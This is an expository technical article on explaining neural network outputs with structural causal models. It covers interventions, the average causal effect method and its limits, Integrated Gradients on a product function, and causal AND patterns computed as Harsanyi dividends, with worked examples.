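# Explaining neural network outputs with structural causal models and causal patterns of input variables

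## Structural causal models and what it means to explain an output

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable weights. Training tunes the weights on examples, and afterwards they stay fixed. The trained network turns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a row of a table, into one or more scores, and the same input always gives the same scores. Explaining an output means finding what in the input produced it. One family of methods does this with a structural causal model, a set of equations that specify which quantities depend directly on which others. We can use these equations to work out what would happen if someone changed one of the quantities from outside. The idea comes from statistics and computer science, and its best-known advocate is Judea Pearl.

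What these methods explain is narrow: usually a single number, on a single input. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, write the network as v and its output on an input x as v(x), one real number. For a network that sorts inputs into classes, v(x) can be the logit of a class, which is the raw score before the network converts its scores into probabilities, or it can be the log odds. Ren, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Defining and Quantifying the Emergence of Sparse Concepts in DNNs*, take the log odds of the correct class:

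v(x) = log( p / (1 − p) ),

where p is the probability that the network gives to that class. A probability of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.9 becomes about 2.2, and 0.99 about 4.6. Probabilities run into a ceiling at 1, so contributions to them cannot simply add up. Log odds have no ceiling, which suits an explanation that works by addition. For a language model the same formula applies to the next token (a word or piece of a word) in place of the class.

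A neural network is a closed, deterministic system, and anyone with the code can follow its arithmetic step by step. Yet doing so does not answer the questions people actually have, such as whether the network treats all groups fairly. A post from the Stanford AI Lab calls this a paradox. Harradon, Druce and Ruttenberg (2018), in *Causal Learning and Explanation of Deep Neural Networks via Autoencoded Activations*, similarly argue that a causal model with every neuron as a variable would be technically correct but would not help a person who wants to know whether the head in a picture led the network to detect a pedestrian. They also argue that explanations must be causal models, because someone who asks why a network gave an output is asking which changes to the input would change the output and which would not. This is probably too strong as a claim about all explanation, since the arithmetic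 explains something too, but it seems right for the questions that users and auditors ask.

### Variables, equations and interventions

A structural causal model, or SCM, has three ingredients. In the notation of Strobel, Azeem and Leue (2026), in *Computing Actual Causes for Neural Network Predictions under Structured Causal Inputs*, they are the variables V that the model is about, the background factors U that lie outside it, and one equation for each variable in V:

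X_j := f_j(PA_j, U_j).

Here PA_j is the set of "parents" of X_j, its direct causes among the other variables, and U_j stands for everything else that affects X_j. Drawing an arrow from each parent to the variable it affects gives the model's graph. If the arrows form no loops, the background factors U_j together determine the values of all the variables X_j.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) has a small example about a woman named Cheryl. Now and then she has a potassium deficiency, which she cannot feel. It makes her likely to eat a banana and likely to get a migraine. Bananas do nothing to her head. Three variables that take the values 0 and 1 are enough: K for the deficiency, B for the banana, M for the migraine. The example comes with probabilities, and these equations reproduce them:

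- K = U_K
- B = K ⊕ U_B
- M = K ⊕ U_M

The sign ⊕ means "exclusive or", which flips the value of K when the background factor is 1 and leaves it unchanged when the factor is 0. Let U_K equal 1 on 20% of days, and let U_B and U_M each equal 1 on 10% of days, with all three independent. Cheryl then eats a banana with probability 0.9 on a day with the deficiency and 0.1 on any other day. She gets a migraine with the same probabilities. The graph has arrows from K to B and from K to M, but none between B and M.

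Suppose Cheryl keeps a diary of bananas and migraines. The probability of a migraine is about 0.65 on days when she eats bananas and about 0.12 on other days, so bananas appear to trigger her migraines.

An intervention shows that they are harmless. To intervene on a variable is to set its value from outside, overriding the equation that normally determines it and leaving every other equation alone. Pearl writes setting B to 1 as do(B = 1). In Cheryl's model, this replaces the equation B = K ⊕ U_B with B = 1. The equation for M does not contain B, so the probability of a migraine is 0.26 under both do(B = 1) and do(B = 0). Intervening on the deficiency does change the probability, which is 0.9 under do(K = 1) and 0.1 under do(K = 0). The whole correlation in the diary came from confounding by K, which is a common cause of B and M.

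Even with a better diary and a blood test every morning, Cheryl could not have found this out from the frequencies alone. In a rival model, bananas cause the deficiency and the deficiency causes migraines, so the arrows run from B to K to M. With suitable numbers, this model fits the improved diary exactly as well, because a chain and a fork with the same middle variable imply the same pattern of dependence and independence. But in the rival model do(B = 1) gives a migraine with probability 0.65, so the same records are compatible with both 0.26 and 0.65. Choosing between them takes an experiment or knowledge from outside the records, such as which event comes first. A network that learns from records has the same limit.

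An intervention must also affect the outcome only through the variable it sets. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* describes an experimenter who gives patients a drug that does nothing, but they recover faster because being treated has a placebo effect. The experimenter did set the variable "took the drug" from outside, but doing so affected recovery through the placebo effect, so the faster recovery is no evidence that the drug works. Changing a network's input raises the same problem if the network reacts to how the change was made.

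### Causes of the output and causes in the world

Asking what in the input made a trained network give a particular output is different from asking what in the world causes the thing it predicts. For example, a loan model's score may depend on an applicant's postcode even if living there doesn't make anyone default.

In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately built a bad classifier for which the two answers differ. They picked 20 training photographs of wolves and huskies so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. Then they trained a simple classifier on image features from a network Google had already trained. On 60 more photographs, it output "wolf" when there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's color or pose.

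The snow is a cause of this output. If we paint it out of a wolf photograph and change nothing else, the output should switch to "husky". The 60 photographs show only that the output is correlated with snow, while editing a photograph is an intervention, which takes one run of the classifier to test. The snow is only correlated with the animal being a wolf, since clearing it from the real scene would not change the animal. Here the correlation came from the researchers' choice of pictures. In an ordinary photo collection, it could come from a common cause, since cold regions have both snow and wolves.

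Ribeiro and colleagues then showed the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. At first, 10 trusted the classifier and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After they saw explanations marking the parts of the image behind each prediction, 3 trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. The sample is small, but the result shows how the two questions work together. The explanations showed only that the classifier was using snow. The students could recognize this as a flaw because they already knew that snow in a picture does not make the animal a wolf.

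*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses one symbol for the true property of an object and another for the number fed into the algorithm. Normally the two are equal, but an intervention on the input changes the number without changing the object. Janzing and colleagues point out that the only causal knowledge needed to compute the effect of setting an input is that the inputs cause the output. We don't need to know how the object's true properties affect each other.

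Confounding can still arise if one observes inputs when one should set them. Janzing and colleagues give the example of f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, which ignores its second input. In the data, both inputs are 0 or 1 and always match. The average output is 1 among cases with x₂ = 1 but 1/2 overall, so x₂ appears to matter. If one instead sets x₂ to 1 while x₁ varies as usual, the average stays at 1/2.

Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, make the questions precise by defining when a feature (an input, or the real-world quantity behind it) is irrelevant. A feature is functionally irrelevant if two inputs that differ only in that feature always get the same output. It is causally irrelevant if intervening to change its value never changes the distribution of the real outcome. The paper also defines statistical irrelevance (the feature carries no information about the outcome) and predictive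 irrelevance (leaving the feature out does not reduce accuracy), and warns against benchmarking methods against each other when the methods target different notions.

Flaxman, Carr and colleagues (2026) show in *FADO* how far prediction and causation can diverge. They generated data from five small SCMs, so that they knew the true effect of every intervention, and compared those effects with scores from SHAP, a popular method for dividing a prediction among the features.

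| The feature's place in the causal graph | High SHAP score? | Would changing it in the world change the outcome? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct cause of the outcome | Yes | Yes |
| Link between an earlier cause and the outcome | Yes | Yes |
| Earlier cause that acts only through that link | No | Yes |
| Effect of the outcome | Yes | No |
| Joint effect of the outcome and another feature | Yes | No |
| Shares a common cause with the outcome | No | No |

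The last row holds only if the predictor also receives the common cause as an input. Without that input, the confounded feature becomes useful for prediction. The earlier cause in the third row is the opposite of the snow. It affects the outcome but adds nothing to the prediction, because the link already carries its information.

An input can affect the output even if it is uncorrelated with the outcome. *Feature salience* (2026) discusses such inputs, which statisticians call suppressors. Suppose one input measures a signal plus some noise, and a second input measures only the noise. A good predictor of the signal subtracts the second input from the first. The second input then has a large effect on every output, even though by itself it provides no evidence about the signal.

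Published work does confuse the two questions. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) lists statements found in applied papers, including that a feature caused a prediction to be positive and that one feature matters more than another "for the underlying phenomenon". It argues that standard attribution methods such as SHAP support neither claim without strong assumptions about how the data arose. This is plainly correct for the claim about the phenomenon, but it looks too strict for the claim about the prediction. An attribution score does not establish that a feature caused a prediction, but one can test this by changing the feature's value and running the network again, without any theory of where the data came from. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) gives an example of the more serious mistake. When an explanation shows that a credit model relies on age, it leaves open whether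 age affects creditworthiness, stands in for some other variable, or reflects historical bias in the data.

### Three ways to apply the model to a network

Chattopadhyay, Manupriya and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Network Attributions*, treat the network's layers as the structural causal model (SCM), with each layer defined by equations in the layer below. They measure the average causal effect of a single input, which is roughly how far the expected output moves when someone sets that input to a given value. Ren and colleagues, and later Zhang and colleagues, build an SCM over the masked states of one input, which are copies of it with some parts blanked out. They use it to break one output down into the effects of causal patterns, which are combinations of parts that act together. Strobel and colleagues build the SCM over the real-world relations among the inputs. They look for the actual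 causes of a prediction, which are the minimal sets of inputs whose change could have altered it.

The three approaches require different amounts of knowledge about the world. When the model describes the network's layers, the network itself provides the equations, but Chattopadhyay and colleagues also assume that the inputs do not cause one another, though a hidden common cause may affect several at once. They defend this assumption for images by noting that a person can paint over one part of a picture without necessarily changing the neighboring pixels. When the model describes masked states, the analyst chooses which parts of the input to mask, so they do not need to know how the real things behind the inputs are related. Ren and colleagues say that they study causality between the network's input and its output, not the "natural true causality" that the data may contain.

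An explanation sometimes has to account for relations among the inputs. *Decomposition of Global Feature Importance into Direct and Associative Components (DEDACT)* (2021) points out that even when an input has no effect on the prediction, the real-world quantity behind it may affect the prediction through other inputs that it influences. In the loan example of Strobel and colleagues, high expenses can push an applicant's cashflow below zero, and the network receives both as inputs. Changing the cashflow entry by hand shows its effect on the prediction but not the role of the expenses behind it. Tracing the prediction back to those expenses requires a causal model of applicants, which can come from domain knowledge or be learned from data. Strobel and colleagues assume that a faithful model is given. Even with that model, they explain why the network rated the applicant a high risk, not whether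 or why the applicant would default.

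## Measuring the causal effect of one input at a time

Chattopadhyay and colleagues treat the network's layers as the SCM. They believed theirs was the first causal method for attribution, the task of scoring how much each input affects an output. Their method draws a curve for each input that shows the network's average output, relative to a reference level, when the input is set to each possible value.

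### From layers to inputs and outputs

In a feedforward network, each neuron above the input layer computes one number from the layer below, and the last layer holds the outputs. We can treat the network as an SCM by making each neuron a variable, with the formula for its value as its equation. The background factors U represent whatever in the world produced the data, and they act only on the input layer. All arrows point from a lower layer to a higher one, so there are no loops.

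The hidden neurons then drop out by substitution. Suppose that a small network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and one output:

- h₁ = g₁(x₁, x₂)
- h₂ = g₂(x₁, x₂)
- y = k(h₁, h₂)

Substituting the first two equations into the third gives y = k(g₁(x₁, x₂), g₂(x₁, x₂)), which we can write as y = f(x₁, x₂). In the graph, this deletes each hidden neuron and draws an arrow from each of its parents to each of its children. In a deeper network, we repeat this layer by layer until only inputs and outputs remain. The result is the network written as a function of its inputs. The causal model therefore adds nothing to our knowledge of how the network computes, but it gives a precise meaning to setting an input, as opposed to observing it.

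### The average causal effect

For an input with two values, the average causal effect (ACE) is the expected output under do(x = 1) minus the expected output under do(x = 0). Most network inputs take a continuous range of values, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues define the effect of setting input x_i to a particular value α:

ACE(x_i = α) = E[y | do(x_i = α)] − R_i.

The first term, the interventional expectation, is the average output when x_i is set to α and the other inputs vary as they do in the data. R_i, the reference expectation, is the average of the first term over values of α drawn uniformly between the input's minimum and maximum. If the average output is the same for every value of x_i, the two terms are equal and the effect is zero. An analyst who knows a meaningful comparison point, such as a normal blood pressure, can instead use the expected output at that point as R_i.

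For example, let the output be the product ab, let a range from 0 to 4, and let b average 10 in the data. Setting a to α gives an expected output of 10α. Averaging this evenly over the range of a gives a reference expectation of 20, so the ACE of a = 3 is 30 − 20 = 10.

The effects of the inputs need not add up to the output, or to the difference between the output and any baseline. Chattopadhyay and colleagues accept this because they want to measure how strongly each input affects the output, not to divide the output among the inputs.

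The curve resembles an older one from statistics, the partial dependence plot, which Jerome Friedman described in 2001. The plot shows a model's average output when one input is set to each value in turn and the others keep their values from the data. This average equals the interventional expectation whenever setting one input does not change the others. *Causal Dependence Plots* (2023) identifies these plots with the natural direct effect, a causal effect that excludes any influence one input has through another.

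### Computing the curve

The direct way to estimate E[y | do(x_i = α)] is to set x_i to α in every training example, run the network on each one and average the outputs. With n training examples, this takes n runs for each value of α, and the estimate is noisy when the sample is small. Chattopadhyay and colleagues replace the runs with a second-order Taylor expansion, which approximates a function near a point using its value, slope and curvature there.

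The point they choose is μ, the vector of input means, with the i-th entry replaced by α. Averaging the expansion over the other inputs gives

E[y | do(x_i = α)] ≈ f(μ) + ½ Tr(H · C).

H is the matrix of second derivatives of f at μ, C is the covariance matrix of the inputs under the intervention, and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries of their product. The slope terms vanish because deviations from a mean average to zero. The curvature term remains because the average output of a curved function differs from its output at the average input. For example, if x is −1 half the time and 1 the other half, the mean of x² is 1, but the square of the mean is 0. The second derivative of x² is 2 and the variance of x is 1, so the correction is ½ · 2 · 1 = 1, which equals the difference between those two values.

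The means and covariances come from the training data, except that the row and column for x_i in C are set to zero because x_i is fixed at α. For f(a, b, c) = abc, the formula gives α(μ_b μ_c + Cov(b, c)) when a is set to α. This result still depends on how b and c vary together, but not on any correlation between a and the other two. The formula is exact for this function, but for a real network it is an approximation around a single point, and the average input may not resemble any actual example.

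In a second stage, the method fits a polynomial in α to the computed values for each input, using Bayesian model selection to choose the polynomial's degree. The fit also produces a variance, and a large variance is a sign that more values of α are needed. Integrating the polynomial over the input's range gives the reference expectation. After that, looking up the effect of any value takes almost no time.

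Computing H is slow when there are many inputs, but the formula needs only the curvature along the directions in which the inputs vary together. For each such direction v, one can run the network at μ and a tiny step either side of it along v, then work out the curvature from the three outputs. On a network with four hidden layers trained on the MNIST handwritten digits, this took 0.04 seconds per computation, against 3.04 seconds for the exact calculation, and gave almost identical correction terms. The comparison did not test how close the whole expansion comes to the true average.

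### Why setting one input leaves the others alone

Using covariances from the training data is valid only if setting x_i does not change the distribution of the other inputs. To meet this condition, Chattopadhyay and colleagues assume that inputs do not cause one another, though they may share a hidden common cause.

Intervening on one input x_i does not change the distribution of another input x_j. Any path between them in the graph must run through a hidden common cause or through an output. The intervention removes every arrow into x_i, which breaks the paths through a common cause. On a path through an output, arrows from both inputs meet at the output, and sharing an effect does not by itself make two causes dependent. (They would become dependent if one looked only at cases with a particular output, but here one averages over all cases.) The paper presents this result as a proved proposition,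 but the proof assumes that every correlation between inputs comes from a common cause.

A hidden common cause could still bias the estimated effect if it also affected the output directly, as the potassium deficiency affected Cheryl's migraines. This cannot happen in a neural network because, as Kancheti, Reddy and colleagues (2021) point out in *Matching Learned Causal Effects of Neural Networks with Domain Priors*, the output's only parents are the network's inputs, and the analyst observes all of them.

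Whether the assumption holds depends on what "input" means. If an input is a number in the network's first layer, the assumption holds automatically for a feedforward network, because changing one of these numbers doesn't change the others. If it is the real quantity that the number represents, the assumption is often false, as with the loan applicant's expenses and cashflow. The ACE is therefore best understood as the effect of changing a number in the first layer, the kind of intervention Janzing and colleagues recommend.

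Under this reading, the average will include combinations that never occur, such as an income of zero with a large monthly savings deposit, and nobody has checked the network's behavior on them. Kancheti and colleagues explicitly assume that any value of the input can occur with any combination of the other inputs found in the data, an assumption that real data often violate.

A recurrent network can break the assumption even for edited entries. It reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a hidden state from each step to the next. Copying the network once per time step removes the loops, and if outputs never return as inputs, the copied network can be treated like a feedforward one. But a network that predicts a flight's path may take its own output at one second as its input for the next. Setting an input at time t then changes the output at t, which changes the input at t + 1. Because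 one input now causes another, the covariances in the training data no longer apply.

Generating the data that the intervention would produce fixes this. For each training sequence, one keeps the recorded values up to time t, overwrites the chosen entry with α and lets the network generate the rest from its own predictions. The means and covariances of these simulated sequences go into the same formula. This again requires running through the whole training set for every value of α. To limit the computation, Chattopadhyay and colleagues use the network's derivatives to estimate how many steps back an input still strongly affects the output, and ignore anything earlier.

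### The product of two numbers

The paper mainly compares its method with Integrated Gradients, which dates from 2017. Integrated Gradients moves all the inputs in a straight line from baseline values to their actual values. At each small step, it multiplies the output's slope with respect to each input by the distance that input moved, and the sum of these products is the input's score. The scores add up to the difference between the output at the actual values and the output at the baseline.

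Chattopadhyay and colleagues test integrated gradients on *f*(*a*, *b*) = *ab*, with a baseline value of 2 for both inputs. For the input (3, 5), the scores are 3.5 for *a* and 7.5 for *b*. For (3, 100), the scores are 51 and 245. Chattopadhyay and colleagues call the change in *a*'s score misleading because *a* and its baseline are the same in both cases, and they attribute the whole change in the output to *b*.

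That is true of the change from 15 to 300, because only b differs between the two inputs. But the scores describe something else, namely how each output differs from f(2, 2) = 4, and a did move from 2 to 3 on the way to both. Expanding the product around the baseline separates the contributions:

ab = 4 + 2(a − 2) + 2(b − 2) + (a − 2)(b − 2).

| Contribution | Input (3, 5) | Input (3, 100) |
|---|---|---|
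| a alone, 2(a − 2) | 2 | 2 |
| b alone, 2(b − 2) | 6 | 196 |
| a and b jointly, (a − 2)(b − 2) | 3 | 98 |
| Integrated Gradients score of a | 2 + 1.5 = 3.5 | 2 + 49 = 51 |
| Integrated Gradients score of b | 6 + 1.5 = 7.5 | 196 + 49 = 245 |

On its own, a contributes 2 in both cases. All of the increase in its score comes from the joint term, which Integrated Gradients splits in half. *A General Taylor Framework for Unifying and Revisiting Attribution Methods* (2021) shows that the method always divides joint terms in proportion to each input's power, so a would get two thirds of a term like (a − 2)²(b − 2).

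An intervention confirms that the joint term is a property of the function. Raising a from 2 to 3 adds 5 to the output when b is 5, and 100 when b is 100. *Higher-Order Feature Attribution* (2025) defines an interaction as one input's influence on the prediction depending on the value of another, and distinguishes it from correlation between the inputs. The score of 51 therefore correctly reflects that a matters more when b is large.

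Integrated Gradients also gives the answer that Chattopadhyay and colleagues wanted if the baseline is chosen to match their question. Along a line from (3, 5) to (3, 100), it assigns a score of 0 to a and 285 to b. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* uses the same function to show that the scores depend on the baseline. At (1, 1), the scores are ½ and ½ from a baseline of (0, 0), but 0 and 1 from a baseline of (1, 0), and neither pair is wrong.

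A better objection to the number 51 is that the 98 comes from a and b together, and nothing in the function assigns 49 of it to a. The ACE avoids this arbitrary split, but only by ignoring the current value of b. In the earlier example, where b averages 10, the ACE of a = 3 is 10 in both cases, which is correct on average. But the actual effect of moving a from 2 to 3 is 5 in one case and 100 in the other.

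The paper is also inconsistent about the right answer. Its main text says that a and b have equal causal strength, but its appendix says that the second input of the same function really contributes more at (5, 1000). Doubling either number doubles the product, which supports the main text.

### What the experiments found

The experiments date from 2019 and use small networks. One network classified irises into three species from the length and width of their petals and sepals. Its ACE curves showed that small petals raised the score for *setosa*, medium ones for *versicolor* and large ones for *virginica*, which matches both the data and a decision tree trained on the same flowers. The Taylor expansion assumes a smooth network, but this one used ReLU neurons, whose response is two straight lines joined at a corner. Their second derivative is zero except at the corner, so the correction term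 can capture curvature only from the final conversion into class scores, if the network has one.

A more informative test used artificial sequences of 10 to 15 numbers. The first three numbers lay near 1 for one class and near −1 for the other, and the rest were noise around zero. A recurrent network with a single hidden neuron reached 98.94% accuracy. Integrated Gradients gave positive scores to all three of the informative numbers, whereas the ACE gave the third a score of zero. This looked like a mistake by the new method, so Chattopadhyay and colleagues replaced each of the three with noise in turn and ran a million test sequences:

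| Number replaced by noise | Predictions that changed | Average test error |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1,956 | 0.01068 |
| Second | 9 | 0.01072 |
| Third | 0 | 0.01059 |
| None | – | 0.01059 |

The score of zero for the third number was right, because the network had learned to ignore it even though it was informative. This is good evidence because it comes from intervening on the network rather than from expectations about it. In the same table, both methods scored the second number well above zero, but replacing it changed only 9 predictions in a million. The numbers are redundant, so the others can still determine the class when one is missing. Replacing one input at a time therefore reveals little about the effect of redundant inputs.

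The flight experiment used NASA recordings and a recurrent network that needed the repair because it fed its outputs back as inputs. On one flight, a slippery runway had kept the pilot from braking in time. For the sideways acceleration 60 seconds after touchdown, the method found strong effects from acceleration, pitch and roll during the preceding 7 seconds, which agrees with the flight recorder report. The method found no such pattern for a normal flight, while Integrated Gradients showed no stark difference between the two flights. Because the experiment compares two flights by eye, it illustrates the method more than it tests it.

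### What later work kept

Some researchers use causal effects as a training goal. Kancheti and colleagues penalize a network during training when an input's effect on the output has the wrong shape, for instance when an applicant's race affects a loan decision at all. In *Contrastive ACE*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2021) compute the ACE of each internal feature and train the network so that these effects are similar across images of the same class, hoping it will work on unfamiliar kinds of images.

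The method's assumption that inputs do not cause one another drew the most criticism, including from a member of the original team. In *Towards Learning and Explaining Indirect Causal Effects in Neural Networks*, Reddy, Bachu and colleagues (2023) object that the method captures only direct effects, and they add connections between inputs to capture indirect ones. They compared several methods' estimates with the total effects in the data, which include effects that pass through other inputs. On a synthetic dataset, the average error was 0.08 for the 2019 method, 0.11 for Integrated Gradients and 0.06 for the new network. On protein data, the errors were 0.71, 1.05 and 0.22, in the same order. The 2019 method was not designed to measure total effects, so its errors here reflect that mismatch rather than faulty calculations. Reddy and colleagues also say it assumes independent inputs, which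 is too strong, since it allows inputs to be correlated through a common cause.

On three sets of simulated flights, the original computation took between 64 and 176 minutes. Storing the means and covariances in advance and approximating the second derivatives reduced this to 3 minutes or less.

Saha, Rathore and colleagues (2025), in *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks*, also treat the network as an SCM but reverse the assumption about its inputs, letting them cause one another and ruling out hidden common causes. They aim to separate an input's own contribution from the influence it passes on from other inputs. *Causal Integrated Gradients* (2026) adds a causal graph of the inputs to integrated gradients. The effect of ignoring dependencies between inputs varies with the data, but in a case study on food assistance, Strobel and colleagues found that it more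 than doubled the median number of reported causes.

Later papers used the layered model but not the ACE as defined here. Ahmad, Béreux and colleagues, in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, credit the 2019 paper with the first view of a network's inner structure as an SCM, but intervene on the connections between neurons instead of the inputs. Diallo, Belle and Patras (2024), in *Neural Networks Decoded*, change inputs and track the effects through the layers. However, they use "average causal effect" for a different quantity, based on how far the distribution of a layer's normalized outputs shifts, so their numbers are not comparable with the ones here. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) writes a small network as an SCM with one equation per layer, and treats switching off a neuron, or copying in its value from another run, as an intervention. These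 interventions require the hidden neurons to stay in the model, which rules out the substitution that simplified the 2019 method by removing them.

### What the average hides

Even with these changes, averaging over the other inputs can hide an input's effect. Suppose that inputs a and b are independent, each equally likely to be −1 or 1, and the network outputs their product. Setting a to 1 gives an output of 1 half the time and −1 the other half, so the expected output is 0. It is also 0 when a is set to −1, and the same holds for b. Every average causal effect is therefore zero, as it would be for a network that always outputs 0, even though changing either input alone always flips the output.

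The two networks have identical curves, so more data or a better approximation would not help tell them apart. That requires setting a and b together and comparing the outputs for all four combinations.

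## Defining causal patterns, their triggering states and their effects

Ren and colleagues mask the parts of one input in every possible combination and run a network on each masked version. They then express each output as a sum of the effects of causal patterns.

### The three-layer graph

Their example is the sentence "sit down and take it easy". Suppose a network scores its sentiment, with each of the six words as an input variable. Masking a word means replacing it with a baseline value that represents its absence, and choosing that value is a separate problem. Each word can be kept or masked, which gives 2⁶ = 64 masked states, from the full sentence to one with every word masked. The SCM describes only these 64 versions of the sentence.

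The bottom layer of the causal graph has one variable per word, X_i, which is 1 if the word is present and 0 if it is masked. These variables have no parents. The analyst sets their values, so masking the word "easy" is the intervention do(X_easy = 0).

The middle layer contains the patterns. For a set of words S, the node C_S holds the pattern's triggering state:

C_S = ∏_{i∈S} X_i.

For S = {take, it, easy}, the triggering state is X_take · X_it · X_easy. The product is 1 when all three words are present, and masking any of them makes it 0. This matches the phrase's meaning, since all three words are needed to mean something like "calm down". A pattern that needs all its variables is an AND pattern, and its order is the number of variables, here 3.

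At the top is the output, which adds up the effects of the patterns whose state is 1:

Y = Σ_S w_S · C_S.

The number w_S is the pattern effect, which can be positive or negative. If "take it easy" has a positive effect on the score, masking "easy" removes that effect and the effect of every other pattern that contains "easy".

The full graph has a node for every subset of the words, so there are 64 patterns as well as 64 masked states. The pattern for the empty subset is always on, because a product of no factors equals 1, and its effect is a constant equal to the output when every word is masked. Ren and colleagues write the equations as probabilities, but each probability is 0 or 1 because nothing is random once the analyst has chosen which words to mask.

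Each middle node represents a pattern, not a neuron. Zhang and colleagues stress that the patterns belong to the network as a whole and have no particular location in it. An analyst can switch off a pattern only by masking at least one of its words, which is one reason to ask whether the pattern nodes are causes in the same sense as the words.

### The effect of a pattern

Any set of numbers w_S would give a graph of this shape. To find the ones that fit the network, Ren and colleagues borrow a formula from game theory, the Harsanyi dividend. It is named after the economist John Harsanyi, and they trace it to Harsanyi (1963), in *A simplified bargaining model for the n-person cooperative game*. In a cooperative game, each group of players can earn a certain amount together, and a group's dividend is the part of its earnings that its smaller subgroups do not already account for. Here the players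 are input variables and the earnings are the network's output:

w_S = Σ_{T⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|T|} v(x_T).

The sum runs over all subsets T of S, including the empty set and S itself. The masked state x_T keeps the variables in T and masks the rest, and |S| is the number of variables in S. An output gets a plus sign if T is smaller than S by an even number of variables, and a minus sign otherwise. If v(ab) is short for the output when only a and b are present, the first few cases are:

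- w_none = v(none)
- w_a = v(a) − v(none)
- w_ab = v(ab) − v(a) − v(b) + v(none)
- w_abc = v(abc) − v(ab) − v(ac) − v(bc) + v(a) + v(b) + v(c) − v(none)

In the third line, v(a) and v(b) each include the fully masked output, so subtracting both removes it twice, and the last term adds it back once. The result is how much a and b jointly add beyond what they add separately.

The earlier table for the product of two numbers contains an example, in which the contributions from a alone, b alone and the two jointly are w_a, w_b and w_ab.

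The formula also distinguishes the two networks that had identical ACE curves, the one that multiplies two inputs equal to −1 or 1 and the one that always outputs 0. For the input (1, 1) and baseline value −1, the product is 1 with both inputs masked, −1 with only one masked and 1 with neither masked. Its effects are therefore w_none = 1, w_a = w_b = −2 and w_ab = 4, while the constant network's effects are all 0.

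### A worked example

Suppose an input has three variables, a, b and c, and the network gives the outputs in the second column below. The third column shows the result of applying the formula to the set of variables in each row.

| Variables present | Output | Effect of the pattern made of exactly these variables | Patterns that are on and have an effect | Sum of their effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
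| none | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| a | 1 | 1 | a | 1 |
| b | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| c | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| a, b | 1 | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 | a | 1 |
| a, c | 1 | 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0 | a | 1 |
| b, c | 2 | 2 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 2 | bc | 2 |
| a, b, c | 6 | 6 − 1 − 1 − 2 + 1 + 0 + 0 − 0 = 3 | a, bc, abc | 1 + 2 + 3 = 6 |

Only three effects differ from zero: w_a = 1, w_bc = 2 and w_abc = 3. The SCM reduces to

Y = X_a + 2 X_b X_c + 3 X_a X_b X_c,

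and the last column equals the output in every row.

Masking a switches off the patterns a and abc, because both contain it. The pattern bc stays on, so the output falls from 6 to 2. Masking either b or c switches off bc and abc, which leaves an output of 1. *Can We Faithfully Represent Absence States to Compute Shapley Values* (Ren, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) gives a similar example. If a network recognizes a bird's head by its forehead, eyes and beak, masking the forehead switches off that pattern but not the pattern made of the eyes and beak alone.

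The three drops in the output are 4, 5 and 5, which add up to 14, although the whole output is only 6. Masking any member of a pattern removes the pattern's entire effect, so testing the variables one at a time counts the effect of bc twice and the effect of abc three times: 1 + 2·2 + 3·3 = 14.

The effect w_bc = 2 is the joint contribution of b and c when a is absent, not their whole joint contribution to the output of 6. When a is present, the same calculation gives v(abc) − v(ab) − v(ac) + v(a) = 6 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 5. The difference, 5 − 2 = 3, is w_abc, which therefore measures how much the presence of a increases the joint contribution of b and c. Ren and colleagues prove that, in general, when a variable is added to a pattern, the new pattern's effect equals the old pattern's effect with that variable present minus its effect with the variable absent.

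### Why the effects always add up

The agreement in the last column of the table holds in general. When the effects are Harsanyi dividends, the graph reproduces the network's output on all 2ⁿ masked states, a property called exact matching. The proof uses inclusion-exclusion, the method of correcting a count by alternately adding and subtracting overlaps.

Take any masked state x_T. An AND pattern S is on in this state exactly when all its variables are in T, so the graph's output is the sum of w_S over the subsets S of T. Replacing each w_S by its formula gives

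Y(x_T) = Σ_{S⊆T} Σ_{L⊆S} (−1)^{|S|−|L|} v(x_L).

Now collect the terms by output. Each v(x_L) appears once for every set S that contains L and lies inside T:

Y(x_T) = Σ_{L⊆T} v(x_L) · [ Σ_{S: L⊆S⊆T} (−1)^{|S|−|L|} ].

Let k be the number of variables that are in T but not in L. To build a set S between the two, we add m of these k variables to L, which we can do in "k choose m" ways. The bracket is therefore

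Σ_m (k choose m)(−1)^m = (1 − 1)^k.

This is 0 whenever k is at least 1. When k is 0, L equals T and the bracket is 1. Every output cancels except v(x_T), so Y(x_T) = v(x_T).

In the example, v(a) = 1 appears four times in the sum for the full input, with a plus sign in w_a and w_abc and a minus sign in w_ab and w_ac, so it cancels. Every other output also cancels except v(abc), which appears only once.

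No other set of AND effects would match. The fully masked state triggers only the empty pattern, which fixes w_none. The state with only variable a present triggers the empty pattern and a, which fixes w_a. Once the effects of all single variables are known, the only unknown left for each pair is its own effect, and the same reasoning applies to larger patterns. Ren and colleagues prove the uniqueness by induction on pattern size.

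The uniqueness holds only once we have fixed the input, the way of dividing it into variables, the baseline values and the decision to describe everything with AND patterns. *Adaptive Sparse Möbius Transforms for Learning Polynomials* (2026) makes the last choice explicit by treating the same numbers, called a Möbius transform, as the coefficients of a function written in an "AND basis". The better-known Fourier basis also describes this function exactly, but with different coefficients. A single AND of d variables has one non-zero coefficient in the AND basis and 2^d in the Fourier basis.

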